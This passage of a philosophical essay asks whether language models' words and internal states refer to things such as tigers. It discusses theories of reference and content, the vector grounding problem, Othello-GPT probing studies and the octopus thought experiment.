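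Koch avoids the question by assuming that models have no mental states and asking whether reference requires them. Kripke's condition could mean that a borrower must intend to use the word as others do, or only that the borrower must not intend to use it differently. Someone who decides to call their aardvark "Napoleon" fails both conditions. A model without intentions fails the first but meets the second, because it doesn't intend to use the word differently. Interpreters also disagree about whether the intention is needed only when someone learns the word or every time they use it. Koch concludes that borrowing a reference requires no intention that a model would have to lack, and extends the argument from names to general terms.

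Kripke's wording favours the stricter reading, since not intending to deviate is different from intending to conform. The weaker reading also implies that when a parrot has learned to say "tiger" from its owner, its squawk refers to tigers, because the parrot has no conflicting intention. Many people will take this as a refutation of the weaker reading. The implication is less strange if we separate what a word refers to from what its producer refers to, as Koch, Mandelkern and Linzen all do. The parrot's word could then refer to tigers, as a word in a recorded announcement does, without the parrot referring to anything.

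In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp argues that words get meaning both from the beliefs and intentions of the people who produce them and from the language they belong to, independently of what any user intends. Human speech has both kinds of meaning, and a model's output has only the second. This seems the most sensible position on the bat case. English already gives "bat" two meanings, and Sita's intention determines which one she expresses, so a model without intentions might leave an ambiguous sentence unresolved. Its word "tiger" could still have a meaning in a sentence about cubs, stripes and deer, where the context leaves only one reasonable reading.

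### Photocopies and invented names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how a model's words could refer even if the model intended nothing and belonged to no community. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and gets copied, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They call this derivative reference, because it depends on what an agent's original words refer to. The copied name refers even though the photocopier responds only to marks on paper and represents nothing as a word, so processing tokens needn't prevent a model's words from referring either.

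A language model also produces new sentences, and their meaning needs a further explanation. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that picks words at random from a body of human text. Each word it copies refers, but if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence means nothing, because the words are in that order by chance. A language model, however, is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. It produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and gibberish when trained on gibberish. They argue that because of this sensitivity, the words it borrows form a meaningful sentence, even when the sentence is new and false.

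Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistics as ours. A model would learn the same weights from those texts as from English ones. This is true, but an externalist can accept it, because the case is a version of Twin Earth. If "tiger" meant teapot in that community, the word would refer to teapots when used by a model trained on their texts and to tigers when used by a model trained on ours, even though the two models were internally identical. The example is a problem only for someone who thinks that the model must contain whatever fixes the reference.

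Lederman and Mahowald think new names are a harder problem. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if nobody had used it for him before, it can't have inherited that reference from the training text.

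In a second task, the model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and describes it using those names. It might draw a tiger and call the longest stripe "Bodo". Nobody could have referred to that stripe earlier, because it didn't exist. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage such tasks but had not tested how reliably they could, so their argument is mainly about what would follow if models succeeded.

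"Bodo" might still get its reference from a person somewhere in the process. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but defends derivative reference and appeals in its subtitle to "design intention". Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's words meant anything. They also find it implausible that the reference comes from the user, because then a name produced in response to a randomly generated prompt should refer to nothing, even if the answer were identical.

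They think readers are a more promising source, but a theory based on readers risks giving meaning to too much. Suppose a species of frog evolved to make a sound like the English word "rain" only on nights before it rained. A listener could learn about the weather from the sound, but the frogs wouldn't be speaking English. They argue that human feedback during training doesn't help either, because models without it could probably invent names nearly as well.

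An easier explanation would be that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a view Lederman and Mahowald associate with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The explanation must be accurate, apply to a wide range of situations and make predictions easy to work out. Attributing to an apple a desire to reach the ground fails this test, because it predicts nothing beyond the fall. Attributing to a model an intention to talk about Robespierre might pass, since it would also predict how the model answers further questions about Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald say that anyone who finds interpretationism plausible should take cases where such explanations succeed as evidence that models have intentions, though they don't claim that interpretationism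 is true. If they are right, the same evidence counts against Hattiangadi and Schoubye.

One could also deny that the invented names refer. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge this option, but it would mean that text which seems perfectly meaningful is not. For Starlight, a less drastic answer may be enough, because the surrounding description uses words already in use and fits only one man. Koch allows that a model could in principle introduce a name by giving a description, and that human users could then adopt the name. In any case, the difficulty concerns new names. People used the word "tiger" for centuries before anyone built a language model, so its reference doesn't depend on how we explain "Bodo".

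### What a cheap reference buys

We can therefore reasonably say, though not with certainty, that a text-only model's word "tiger" refers to tigers. Some will find this disappointing, because the word "tiger" on a photocopy also refers to tigers. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects that a mere historical link between a model's output and an object makes reference "look too thin". Such a link doesn't explain how a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee wants reference to include a "profile" of descriptions, distinctions, inferences and corrections, and argues that models may have a limited version of this profile, derived from human language.

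Rhee is right that the chain doesn't explain what a model can do with a word, but it was never meant to. Counting these abilities as part of reference would blur the distinction that the example of elms and beeches made clear. Most of them belong under inferential competence, where we can test them without first deciding what the word refers to.

Reference does provide a standard for what counts as a mistake, which a recogniser alone can't. If "tiger" refers to a species, the word doesn't apply to the toy that fooled Yudkowsky at dusk, however convincing the toy looks. A model that places wild tigers in Africa is likewise wrong about tigers, as a child who did the same would be.

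But a standard can apply to a speaker who can't meet it. Suppose a villager asks a text-only model whether the animal at the edge of the field is a tiger. The model can refer to tigers and tell the villager what to look for, but it can't see the animal, so the villager has to check.

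## What makes an internal state stand for tigers

The word "tiger" can refer to tigers because people use it that way. But nobody uses the units inside a network to talk about anything, so if one of them stands for tigers, something else must make it do so. A unit is one of the numbers that a layer computes, and it fires when that number is high. Suppose a unit in an image classifier fires when the camera is pointed at a tiger, a photograph of a tiger or certain striped sofas. Most people would call it a tiger unit that fires wrongly for sofas. But we could also call it a unit for tigers, tiger photographs and striped sofas that fires correctly for all three, so we need a reason to prefer the first description.

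Philosophers call what a state represents its content. On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever makes it fire, so the unit's content is "tiger or photograph of a tiger or striped sofa". Anything else that set the unit off would be added to the list, so the unit could never be wrong. This is called the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a phrase joined by "or". Most philosophers think that a state that can't misrepresent doesn't represent either. A theory of content therefore has to distinguish the causes a state represents from those that set it off in error. It also can't rely on an engineer's opinion of what the unit means, because the unit would then have only derived meaning, like ink on a page.

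### Information

The American philosopher Fred Dretske based his theory on the mathematics of communication. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F, for someone who already knows *k*, if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

So the signal has to guarantee that *s* is F, and the receiver can't have known it already. The unit fails this test for tigers. If even one firing in a hundred came from a sofa, the probability of a tiger would be 0.99, short of the required 1, and the detector whose alarms were right 9% of the time falls much further short. The firing guarantees only that there is a tiger or a photograph or a sofa, so if information alone determined what the unit stands for, it would again stand for that disjunction.

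Dretske's solution was a learning period, in which a teacher trains the state until it fires only for the right things. The state gets its content from the information it carries by the end of that period, and any later firing at something else is an error. Suppose the training photographs included many tigers and no striped sofas. The unit learned to fire only for tigers, so its content is "tiger", and firing at a striped sofa a year later is an error.

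Dretske's appeal to a learning period suits a classifier better than a child, because engineers stop adjusting the classifier's weights on a definite date. But the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that it shouldn't matter which things happened to turn up during learning. If someone had put a photograph of a striped sofa in the training set, the unit would have fired at it, so its firing didn't guarantee a tiger even then. Training would probably have corrected the error, but the corrected unit would be different from the one we are asking about. A second problem is that the classifier received only photographs. By Dretske's standard, the best candidate for what the unit's firing guaranteed during training is therefore a photograph of a tiger rather than a tiger.

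### Which connection depends on which

In *A Theory of Content* (1990), Fodor proposed that errors depend on correct cases. A sofa sets off the unit only because it looks like a tiger, while a tiger would set it off even if there were no sofas. On his account, the unit means "tiger" if

1. it is a law, and not a coincidence, that tigers make it fire;
2. if tigers didn't make it fire, sofas wouldn't either;
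3. if sofas didn't make it fire, tigers still would.

Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. The theory needs no learning period, and we can partly test it on a network. An engineer could train the network on more striped sofas until they no longer activated the unit, and tigers probably still would. To test the second condition, she has to stop tigers from activating the unit. If she does this by making the unit ignore stripes, sofas stop activating it too, and on Fodor's theory it means "tiger". If she instead makes whiskers and ears suppress the unit, sofas still activate it, and the dependence is gone. Defenders of the theory can say that only the smallest change counts. But it isn't clear how to measure the size of a change to 25 million weights, or why the smallest one should have anything to do with meaning.

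The photograph is an even harder case. An image of it can have nearly the same pixels as an image of a live tiger, so hardly any change to the network would break the unit's connection to one and leave its connection to the other. Neither connection depends on the other, and the unit's content seems to include both tigers and photographs of them.

Fodor's test may even imply that the unit doesn't mean tigers at all. A tiger makes the unit fire only by producing certain patterns of pixels. If those patterns stopped making it fire, tigers would stop making it fire too, but the patterns would still make it fire if tigers no longer produced them. The unit's connection with tigers therefore depends on its connection with the patterns, so the unit should mean the patterns. Fodor replied to a similar objection about animals that a thing can affect the senses in endlessly many ways, too varied for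 any law to cover. That reply is weaker for a classifier, because its weights define a single function from pixels to firing.

### What the unit is for

Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) sets out a version of teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by function. A thing's function, roughly, is what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it, and a theory of error needs to allow for this kind of failure.

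Millikan explains what a signal means by looking at how it helps those who respond to it. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helped earlier beavers when there really was danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. The same explanation covers the detector that is wrong in nine alarms out of ten. If rangers keep it because the tenth alarm sometimes saves a tiger or a cow, its alarms can mean "tiger" even though most are false. Similarly, if the unit is there because it fired for tigers, then firing for the sofa is an error.

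The main difficulty is that we can describe past successes in several ways. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, including pellets that an experimenter throws. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most such things were flies, and flies were food, so the state that triggers the snap could mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". Selection can't separate properties that nearly always occurred together. Millikan chooses food, because the rest of the frog needed food. Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, chose the small, dark, moving thing, because the frog's visual system responds to those features. If the unit responds to stripes, then on her approach it probably means something like "striped surface", and its response to the sofa is not an error.

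Donald Davidson raised a stranger objection. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact copy of him. The copy has no history, so on Millikan's theory nothing in its head has a function or means anything. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, defends a version of the theory on which the copy's thoughts have meaning because we can still explain them well as optimised to match the world, much as we can explain a chess grandmaster's moves well by the desire to win. This avoids the odd conclusion, but meaning now depends on good explanation instead of history, and we could explain the unit equally well as matching striped surfaces rather than tigers.

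### Does training give the unit a function?

We can write down what training does to a unit. Let *a* be how strongly the unit fires, *w* its weight in the tiger row and *P* the probability that the network gives to "tiger". Let *y* be 1 if the photograph's label is "tiger" and 0 if it isn't. With the usual loss, one photograph changes the weight by

Δw = η × (y − P) × a

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the steps. Suppose η is 0.1, the unit fires at 2, and the network gives "tiger" a probability of 0.3. If the label is "tiger", the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.14. If the picture is of a sofa and the label is "studio couch", the weight falls by 0.1 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.06. Training also adjusts the weights that determine when the unit fires. After many photographs, the unit has its place in the network because its firing went along with the label "tiger".

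On Millikan's account, learning as well as evolution can create functions, so a unit can have a function even though it doesn't reproduce or die. Training on labelled images plausibly gives the unit a function, because the unit's past effects explain why it is there. Firing at a sofa is then an error, because training penalised the unit for firing at sofas whenever they appeared.

It is less clear what the unit's function is to detect, because whenever training strengthened the unit, the photograph showed a tiger, an annotator had labelled it "tiger", and the pixels formed a certain kind of pattern. Firing at tiger posters would probably have counted as success too, so "picture of a tiger" fits this history better than "tiger in front of the lens". On that reading, firing at the photograph someone holds up is correct, and firing at the sofa is an error. A few leopards mislabelled "tiger"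 wouldn't change this, because they don't explain the unit's success. But if annotators had labelled every toy tiger "tiger", firing at toys would have been part of that success.

Some networks are also selected for how well they work in use. If engineers try ten detectors in a forest and keep the one that finds the most live tigers, then that detector makes an error when it responds to a poster of a tiger, even one that looks exactly like the real animal. One could also say that the unit stands for tigers because the engineers wanted a tiger detector. This works for the whole classifier, but the engineers probably had no intention about this particular unit, and content that comes from their intentions is hard to call intrinsic.

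### The vector grounding problem

A text-only model has not been trained even on photographs. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (preprint 2023, final version February 2026), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that such a model's internal states, which are vectors, can still stand for something outside language, however human readers interpret its output. They claim only that these states can have content, which they don't think requires a mind, understanding or consciousness.

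They separate five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it represents | A model's vector for "tiger" and tigers |
| Sensorimotor | Words or concepts and sensory or motor representations, or sensors and the world | "Tiger" and an image of a tiger |
| Relational | Words and other words | "Tiger" and "cat" |
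| Communicative | What two speakers mean | A ranger and a villager agreeing that they both mean the animal |
| Epistemic | Words and stored information | "Tiger" and an entry in a wildlife database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding solves the problem, because most other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. Linking the vector for "tiger" to an image vector leaves open what the image vector is about, and the unit that fires for sofas shows that this question isn't trivial. The argument is less convincing against Harnad, since he also requires a system to act on things and learn from the results, which connects it to the things themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that such direct contact isn't necessary.

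On their account, a state is referentially grounded if it meets two conditions, both taken from teleosemantics:

1. The state carries information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information.

A text-only model can meet the first condition because people who encounter tigers write about them. If tigers had spots instead of stripes, people would have written about spots, and training on that text would have given the model different weights. The model's states therefore carry information about what tigers are like, but not about whether a tiger is nearby. People also rely on second-hand knowledge, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that depending on it *completely* makes a model substantially different from animals.

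Their main argument for the second condition is based on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Suppose someone asks where wild tigers live, and a rater prefers "Asia" to "Africa". Fine-tuning then makes answers like "Asia" more likely and strengthens the states that helped produce them. Whether an answer succeeds depends on where tigers actually live. If certain states survive because they help the model get such facts right, training has selected them for carrying information about tigers.

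It may seem odd that a relatively small adjustment at the end of training can give states content they didn't have before. Gubelmann's view had a similarly awkward consequence. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content is separate from impressive performance, since simple animals have states with content and a system with none could still write well. They also accept that the states of a "swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one, would represent nothing until further training began to give them a history. Yet the model would give the same answers as its trained twin. Nobody will ever come across such a model, so this isn't a practical problem, but it means that two identical files can differ in content. That is hard to accept for anyone who thinks content should help to cause what a system does.

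Raters are a more serious worry, because they reward the answers they believe. If they all thought that tigers lived in Africa, fine-tuning would select for "Africa". Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a model's history of selection gets its connection to the world from human raters. For Cojocariu, organisms achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them, and even very simple minds can do this without representations. That account would also rule out the image classifier, but the objection about raters doesn't depend on it.

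One reply is that teachers also reward answers they believe, and their pupils still end up with thoughts about tigers. Another is that some training doesn't need a rater's opinion. When a model writes a program, a computer can run it and check whether it works. There is no similarly easy check on a claim about wild tigers, so for such claims the argument depends on how well raters' beliefs match the facts.

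Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for an internal state to stand for something in the world. A model can do without them if text can carry the information and fine-tuning can select for it. But even a model that receives pixels may learn only about patterns of pixels, if nothing in its training depends on what those patterns show. Similarly, connecting a language model to a robot doesn't change what its states are about if the model only turns "go to the gate" into commands for a separate controller. Coelho Mollo and Millière think robot models that learn from whether their own actions succeed are better candidates.

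### A board that the model never saw

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their best evidence comes from Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc's colour can therefore depend on many earlier moves.

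In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of Othello. A program had generated the games by choosing legal moves at random. Each game was just a list of squares, with no rules or description of the board. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues then trained the model again without any of the games that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings. It was almost as accurate on the games left out, so it had not simply memorised games.

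To test whether the model kept track of the board, they used a probe, a small separate network that predicts from the model's internal activations whether each square is black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. Similar probes on an untrained model misclassified about a quarter, so most of the information must have come from the model's training and not from the probe.

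But a probe can find information that the model never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations partway through the model until the probe's output showed a changed square, such as a white disc in place of a black one, and then ran the remaining layers. If those layers used this information, the predicted moves should fit the altered board. Compared with the legal moves on that board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the activations were altered and 0.12 after. The method worked even for boards that can't occur in a legal game.

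Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe, because a simple weighted sum of the activations was wrong about more than 20% of squares. Neel Nanda later found that they had been looking for the wrong categories. The model mainly sorts discs by whether they belong to the player about to move or the opponent, rather than by whether they are black or white. This makes sense for a model that predicts both players' moves. A weighted sum is enough to identify those categories.

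Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned to play and to represent the layout of the board, and their learned features were very similar, so the result evidently doesn't depend on one small network.

This is good evidence that training on prediction can select states because they track what produced the data. The model's states carry information about the board, later layers use it, and training favoured those states because the board determines which moves are legal. But a list of Othello moves fixes the colour of every square, whereas all the sentences ever written about tigers leave much about them open, and some of those sentences are false. The games also came from a program, with no physical board, so the states represent a position in a game, which is more abstract than an animal.

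Pictures can still help. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, trained a model on images of the Othello board as well as lists of moves. It predicted moves better than models trained on only one of these, and its internal states were less sensitive to irrelevant changes. This fits the view that images aren't necessary for such states, but suggests they may make the states more reliable.

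### Thermostats, sentences and unfamiliar concepts

Is this kind of content too easy to get? In comments on a post by Coelho Mollo and Millière about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, one reader points out that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Another asks how a language model differs from a PID controller, which we can think of as a more sophisticated thermostat. It sets the heating to

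u = K₁e + K₂ ∫e dt + K₃ (de/dt)

Here *e* is the gap between the desired and the actual temperature, and an engineer adjusts the three constants until the room stays comfortable. The middle term sums past gaps, so in steady weather it settles at a value that depends on how fast the room loses heat. The engineer keeps the chosen constants because this information about heat loss keeps the room warm. The controller therefore seems to meet both conditions.

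The best reply is probably to accept that the PID controller has a very simple kind of content. This isn't absurd if content doesn't require a mind, and the controller has far less content than a language model would need to describe a tiger. But accepting it makes a positive answer less impressive, because a model's states could be about tigers in the same way that a controller's state is about heat loss. The reader who raised the controller also objects that humans judge success in both cases. That alone doesn't seem decisive, because farmers have for centuries chosen which sheepdogs to breed, and the dogs' visual states are still about sheep.

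A more difficult objection is that training may have selected a model's states because they carry information about text rather than tigers. A state that makes "stripes" more likely after "the tiger's" is useful because those words tend to occur together. The state also carries information about tigers, but training may not have kept it for that reason, just as the frog's state may not concern flies. We could test this with a claim that is common in text but false, such as that white tigers are a separate species. Training that rewards the model for repeating the claim selects for information about text, while training that rewards the model for denying the claim because it is false selects for information about tigers.

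Fine-tuning for accuracy sometimes works in this second way, which supports Coelho Mollo and Millière. But a rater who checks the answer in an encyclopedia rewards agreement with the encyclopedia. We can call this selection for facts about tigers only if we count the whole chain linking the rater to tigers, including the zoologists who correct encyclopedias. That is reasonable, since we do the same for a student who learned about tigers from a textbook. However, the student also has many other connections to animals from ordinary life, while the model has only this chain.

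Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's content is "alien", because its training differs so much from the way people learn. Othello-GPT is a mild example. We had words for the categories it used, but researchers first looked for different ones. An image classifier may also have a concept of "tiger-textured" things instead of our concept of tigers. Such a state can still be about the world without matching any of our concepts, but the possible mismatch is a reason not to label a unit "tiger" after looking at a few of the pictures that activate it. Current systems often add search, memory and other tools to a language model, so it can also be unclear whether the content belongs to the model or to the whole system.

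### More than one unit

Rhee thinks debates about grounding focus too much on links between single expressions and single things, a tendency he calls "referential atomism". His alternative, the referential profile, includes memories, feelings and social uses as well as descriptions and corrections. Two people can communicate even if their profiles differ. In his example, one student follows a physics lesson by picturing a diagram, another by doing the algebra and a third by remembering an experiment, yet they can all answer the same questions.

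Rhee argues that training a language model turns the traces of human practice in text into numerical relations among weights and activations, and that the context determines which of these relations become active. His evidence, which he calls indirect, is that models contain features that respond to particular things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Profiles alone don't solve the problem of error. A model's profile that places tigers in Africa could be a mistaken profile of tigers or an accurate profile of an imaginary animal. Rhee responds that a profile includes standards of correction. But those standards come from the people whose text the model learned from, so we still need a chain of use or a history of selection to connect the profile to tigers. Rhee accepts such chains and presents profiles as an addition to them.

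He argues more convincingly that a network has to spread a profile over many units and may superpose it on others, so that the same unit contributes to several profiles. This could explain the unit that fires for both tigers and sofas. Suppose a tiger makes units A and B fire, while a striped sofa makes A and C fire. Someone who looks only at A will conclude that it means "tiger or sofa", but the next layer receives input from all three units and can easily tell the tiger from the sofa. Some apparent disjunctions may therefore disappear when researchers look at the pattern across units. The disjunction "tiger or photograph of a tiger" will remain, because a photograph with the same pixels as a tiger produces the same pattern across all the units.

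## Arguments that text alone cannot give understanding

Even if a text-only model's states are about tigers, it may not understand anything it writes. Two well-known arguments conclude that it can't. One is based on what text leaves out, and the other on the model's lack of senses. But according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

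### The argument from form

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, objected to colleagues who wrote that new language models "understand" or "comprehend" text. They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as ink, bytes or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Meaning, on their definition, is a relation

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains each pair (*e*, *i*) in which people can use *e* to convey *i*. If *e* is "There's a tiger behind you", *i* might be a hiker's intention to make a friend turn round. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. Listeners rely partly on the expression's standing meaning, which stays the same on every occasion, and partly on what they know about the situation. In a toy shop, the same sentence would convey a different intent.

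Their argument is roughly this:

1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between the expression and something outside language.
2. The training data of a text-only model contain only expressions.
3. A system can't learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. Therefore, a text-only model can't learn meaning from its training data.

Bender and Koller's argument is about language models, which they define as systems trained only to predict strings. It doesn't cover image classifiers, whose training data contain both photographs and labels, and Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some meaning from text combined with pictures or records of successful conversations. The argument applies to a current chatbot's basic training, but not necessarily to the finished product, which developers have also tuned on human ratings.

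Bender and Koller support the third premise with research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and babies from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a visitor but not from a recording. But television has pictures, so the Dutch children had more than form and still didn't learn. The studies suggest that children need interaction with other people, which is not the requirement in the argument and may not apply to machines.

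### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and gradually learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

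The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B often responded to similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them, but the octopus can't help.

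The story adds to the argument the prediction that a system without meaning will eventually be found out. This might take a while because people who write English sentences usually mean something by them, so A assumes the octopus does too and does all the work of making sense of its replies. McDermott's readers did something similar for the node called HAPPINESS.

The octopus's words may have their ordinary English meanings anyway. Grindrod (2024) defends this view for language models in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. But the octopus could still fail to understand its own message, just as a person can copy out a meaningful sentence in a language they don't know.

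The prediction looks weaker now than when it was made. When Bender and Koller told GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about the bear and the sticks, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots usually give sensible advice about bears. They are an imperfect test of the prediction, because they have had further training and learned from text that includes a great deal of advice about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. Bender and Koller argue that more text would make no difference, because people constantly think of new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that the octopus has no alternative to memorising. Othello-GPT didn't need to memorise games, because it kept track of the board.

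The octopus story is more convincing about coconuts. If someone put a coconut and a mango in front of the octopus, it couldn't use what it had learned from telegraph messages to tell which was which. A text-only model is in the same position with a tiger and a leopard. But Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and he still meant something by both words. The octopus clearly can't recognise coconuts, but that alone doesn't show that the word "coconut" means nothing to it.

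### Does meaning have to lead outside language?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the premise that meaning is a relation to something outside language, at least as a general rule. They note that people understand "justice" although they can't point to it, and "aphid-sized accordion" although none exist.

Their best example is the postage stamp. Everyone can picture a typical one, but stamps could be made of glass, or be larger than a house for posting very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who learned the word had thought of all these possibilities, so they can't have learned a list of the things it refers to. They learned roughly that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards came along, people knew immediately that they could buy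 stamps with them, because they connected "stamp" with "payment".

Piantadosi and Hill hold a version of conceptual role theory, on which a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. The role of "tiger" includes being a cat, hunting deer and being dangerous to meet. A model can learn all this from text. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. On their view, the octopus has an incomplete concept of coconuts because it doesn't know what they look like, much as people had an incomplete concept of water before they knew that it was H₂O.

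Some of these examples are counterexamples only to the simpler view that every meaningful word has a referent. Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of communicative intents, which they say can be about a "purely hypothetical world in the speaker's mind". Someone can intend to talk about an aphid-sized accordion, so that example is consistent with their definition.

The theory also fits "tiger" less well than "postage stamp". Anything that does a stamp's job is a stamp, but Kripke's striped reptiles could have the tiger's place in all our beliefs without being tigers. Conceptual roles explain what people can infer from a word much better than they explain which animals it applies to. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) draws a similar distinction in Frege's terms. If meaning is reference alone, the octopus argument has some force, but if meaning also includes sense, one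 can argue that a model's representations carry the sense.

Piantadosi and Hill are more convincing when they say that we can't tell what a system means from its training data or objective. If meaning depends on how internal states relate to each other, researchers have to examine those states. Bender and Koller intend their argument to work without doing so, so it depends entirely on how they define meaning and describe the data.

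### What else the text contains

A text-only model's training data contain only strings, but some strings give a lot of information about what other strings mean. Programmers write tests such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", which state that two expressions have the same value, and most of these tests pass. English has similar sentences, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns". Text also contains translations, worked sums and programs printed alongside their outputs.

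Bender and Koller consider this in another thought experiment, in which a model reads all the Java code on GitHub and then has to work out what a new program does when it runs. They expect it to fail, because code alone doesn't show what running it produces. They accept that tests provide some of this information, but argue that a human developer would first have to enable the model to identify and interpret tests, which would be partial grounding. This seems too strict. Training on prediction already rewards a model for learning what can follow "assert", and nobody had to tell Othello-GPT that its strings were moves on a board.

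Translation is a harder case for Bender and Koller. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023) that language models can translate well after training on separate texts in two languages, without any examples that pair a sentence with its translation. Bender and Koller discussed early systems of this kind and wrote that if they became as accurate as systems trained on paired sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That position is consistent, but if they can respond to any success in this way, no performance on a text-only task will count as evidence against their argument.

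Chalmers accepts that text doesn't logically determine its meaning, but argues that a hypothesis about meaning can still be the best explanation of the text, just as gravity is the best explanation of how the moon moves. His example is a large collection of questions and answers about the New York subway, such as how to get from 8th Street to City Hall (three stops downtown on the N, R or W line). A good way to predict the answers is to work out a map of the network and which station each name stands for. This challenges the premise that a system can't learn a relation from data about only one side of it, because that data also contains evidence about the other side.

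The subway is a favourable example, though, because questions about routes contain a lot of information about how stations are connected. A model could learn the whole map from these questions without learning that the stations are underground.

### What a learner can recover from assertions

How much could assertions teach a perfect learner? Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied this mathematically. Their learner can put questions to an oracle, an imaginary source of correct answers. Each question is about two expressions, *e* and *e′*, in a context κ, which is the text before and after them:

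ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if *e* and *e′* have the same value in κ, and 0 if they don't

The learner can ask the oracle any finite number of questions, and must then produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which has no access to the oracle, receives two of these representations and a context, and must decide whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If the second program is always right, the learner has *emulated* the language's meaning. The oracle provides more information than real text, which contains answers to only some of these questions, and some of those answers are wrong.

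Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation is possible if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Simple arithmetic is like this, since "2+6" is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each has the same value as "2+6". It stores the position of the first match, which is the position of "8". The search always ends, because it would eventually reach "2+6" itself. Two expressions get the same position exactly when they have the same value, as "2+6" and "3+5" do, so the second program only has to check whether two positions are equal.

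This result is weaker than it sounds, because the learner finds out which expressions have the same value but not what that value is. In a strongly transparent language about animals, it could discover that "tiger" and "largest living species of cat" have the same value without discovering that either has anything to do with animals. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that if meaning is the ability to identify things in the world, a system without grounding lacks it. They were testing Bender and Koller's stronger claim that such a system can't even *emulate* understanding.

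Emulation can become impossible when an expression's value depends on its context. Suppose a nature reserve has a fixed limit on its number of tigers, which may be infinite, and no text states the limit. The sentence "There is room" is true whenever the number of tigers, *n*, is below the limit. The learner can choose any *n* and ask whether "There is room" has the same truth value as "Zero equals zero", which is always true.

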